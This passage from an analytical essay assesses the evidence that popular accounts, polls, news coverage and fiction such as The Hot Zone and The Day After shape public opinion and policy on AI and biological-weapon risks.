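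The headlines were about AI catastrophe in general, so the results apply only indirectly to biological weapons. A story about a pathogen might affect readers more, because nearly everyone remembers a pandemic, or less, because they have heard such warnings before.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction have failed to mobilise the public, partly because people avoid thinking about death and don't see how the warnings relate to their own lives. They report that concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise people, so they have a practical reason to find out which messages work, but also a stake in the answer.

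### Fear and support for regulation

Lerner's experiment is the best evidence in this section that emotion can change which policies people support. Angry participants were more willing to deport foreigners without valid visas, while frightened participants were more in favour of building ties with Muslim countries. Two people who accept the same account of a threat may therefore support different policies, depending on whether it makes them angry or afraid.

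Pollsters have mostly just asked whether people support a given AI policy. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), an advocacy group, commissioned *AI Toplines* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. Some of its questions mentioned bioweapons and others did not, which allows a rough comparison.

| Policy in the AIPI poll | Mentions bioweapons? | In favour | Against, or prefer the looser option |
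|---|---|---|---|
| Government safety tests of advanced models | Yes | 59% | 23% |
| More focus on safety review than on AI opportunity | Yes | 69% | 19% |
| Mandatory guardrails instead of no regulation | Yes | 78% | 8% |
| Formal safety review before release | No | 65% | 19% |
| Required instead of voluntary review | No | 65% | 22% |
| Formal review instead of light-touch oversight | No | 68% | 20% |
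| Government-led instead of company-led standards | No | 62% | 24% |

Support averaged 69% when the question mentioned bioweapons and 65% when it did not, a gap that the different policies could easily explain. The highest figure, 78%, came from a question where the only alternative was not regulating AI systems at all. Question order also weakens the comparison, because the first question mentioned bioweapons and people may still have had them in mind when they answered the others. A proper test would ask everyone the same question but mention bioweapons to only half of the sample.

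Demand Progress asked survey respondents whether people harmed by faulty AI advice should be able to sue or whether Congress should protect companies from liability. The second option included the example of "helping someone build or use a biological or chemical weapon". Of the respondents, 59% chose the right to sue and 20% chose protection. Few people would want to defend a company in that example, so the result is weak evidence of their views on liability in ordinary cases.

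Support for regulating AI is high even when poll questions don't mention pathogens. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Program for Public Consultation, 2025) describes a University of Maryland survey of 1,202 adults, who read arguments on both sides before answering. In the survey, 79% wanted AI programs that make decisions about people's lives to pass a government test for illegal conduct, bias and security flaws, compared with 81% in March 2024. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on an October poll in which about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers.

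There is even less disagreement about chatbots and weapons. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), a survey of 1,082 adult citizens in early April, before the *Times* published its transcripts, 76% objected to AI giving instructions for making weapons and 7% approved. Popular accounts can hardly change opinion much when most people already object, although they could make people care more about the subject or press politicians to act.

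### Vaccination and Ebola searches

People's actions can be better evidence of fear than their answers to pollsters. In late 2002, after a year of news about anthrax, smallpox and Iraq, researchers led by Robert Blendon of Harvard surveyed 1,006 American adults. About six in ten said they would get the smallpox vaccine if they could. But 30% wrongly believed that someone in the United States had caught smallpox in the previous five years, so part of the demand came from this false belief.

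Most health workers declined the vaccine when the government offered it. Their refusal shows that a stated wish for protection can differ greatly from a decision to accept a risk. It doesn't prove that the public's answers were insincere, because health workers knew more about the vaccine's side effects than the public did.

In *Mass Media and the Contagion of Fear* (2015), Sherry Towers and colleagues studied television's influence in 2014, when a handful of people in the United States had Ebola. They compared the daily number of Ebola news videos from two national networks with Google searches and Twitter posts about the disease. They estimated that each video led to tens of thousands of searches and posts, and that coverage explained 65% to 76% of the variation in them.

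These figures probably overstate the effect of television. A new patient prompts both news coverage and searches, and editors run more stories when they see public interest. A search may also reflect curiosity more than fear. Still, the study measured the behavior of millions of people during weeks of repeated coverage, which an experiment with five headlines cannot do.

### Bestsellers and presidents

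Experiments that show participants an account only once can exaggerate its influence. Participants have to pay attention to something most of the public never reads, nobody contradicts it, and researchers usually ask for their opinions within minutes, before the effect has had time to fade.

An experiment can also miss much of the influence of popular accounts, which may build up over months of coverage, through conversations with friends, and over the many hours a reader spends with *The Cobra Event*. The control group, too, has already seen years of films and news about plagues. If everybody has absorbed the basic story, one more headline will seem to have little effect, even if the story as a whole has shaped what people believe.

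Surveys of the general public can't easily detect the influence of even a very successful book. *The Hot Zone* sold 2.5 million copies. If each copy had gone to a different American adult in the 1990s and changed that person's mind, national opinion would have moved by a little over one percentage point, which is less than the margin of error of about three points in a poll of 1,000 people. Shared copies, reviews and television interviews extend a book's reach, but they make it harder to separate the book's influence from everything else in the news.

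A poll would not show the effect on one powerful reader or viewer. In November 1983 about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear war, and surveys before and after the broadcast found little change in opinion. President Ronald Reagan had seen it a month earlier and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Historians still argue about whether the film affected his later policy. No survey could have settled that question, or whether *The Cobra Event* affected Bill Clinton's policy.

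Surveys of the public cannot show how fiction affects the officials and campaigners who try to write the rules, so researchers have to study those people more directly. For *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*, Carpenter interviewed leading campaigners against autonomous weapons and attended their events to learn how science fiction affected them. Interviews are also limited, because people may not know what influenced them or may prefer to cite something more respectable than a thriller.
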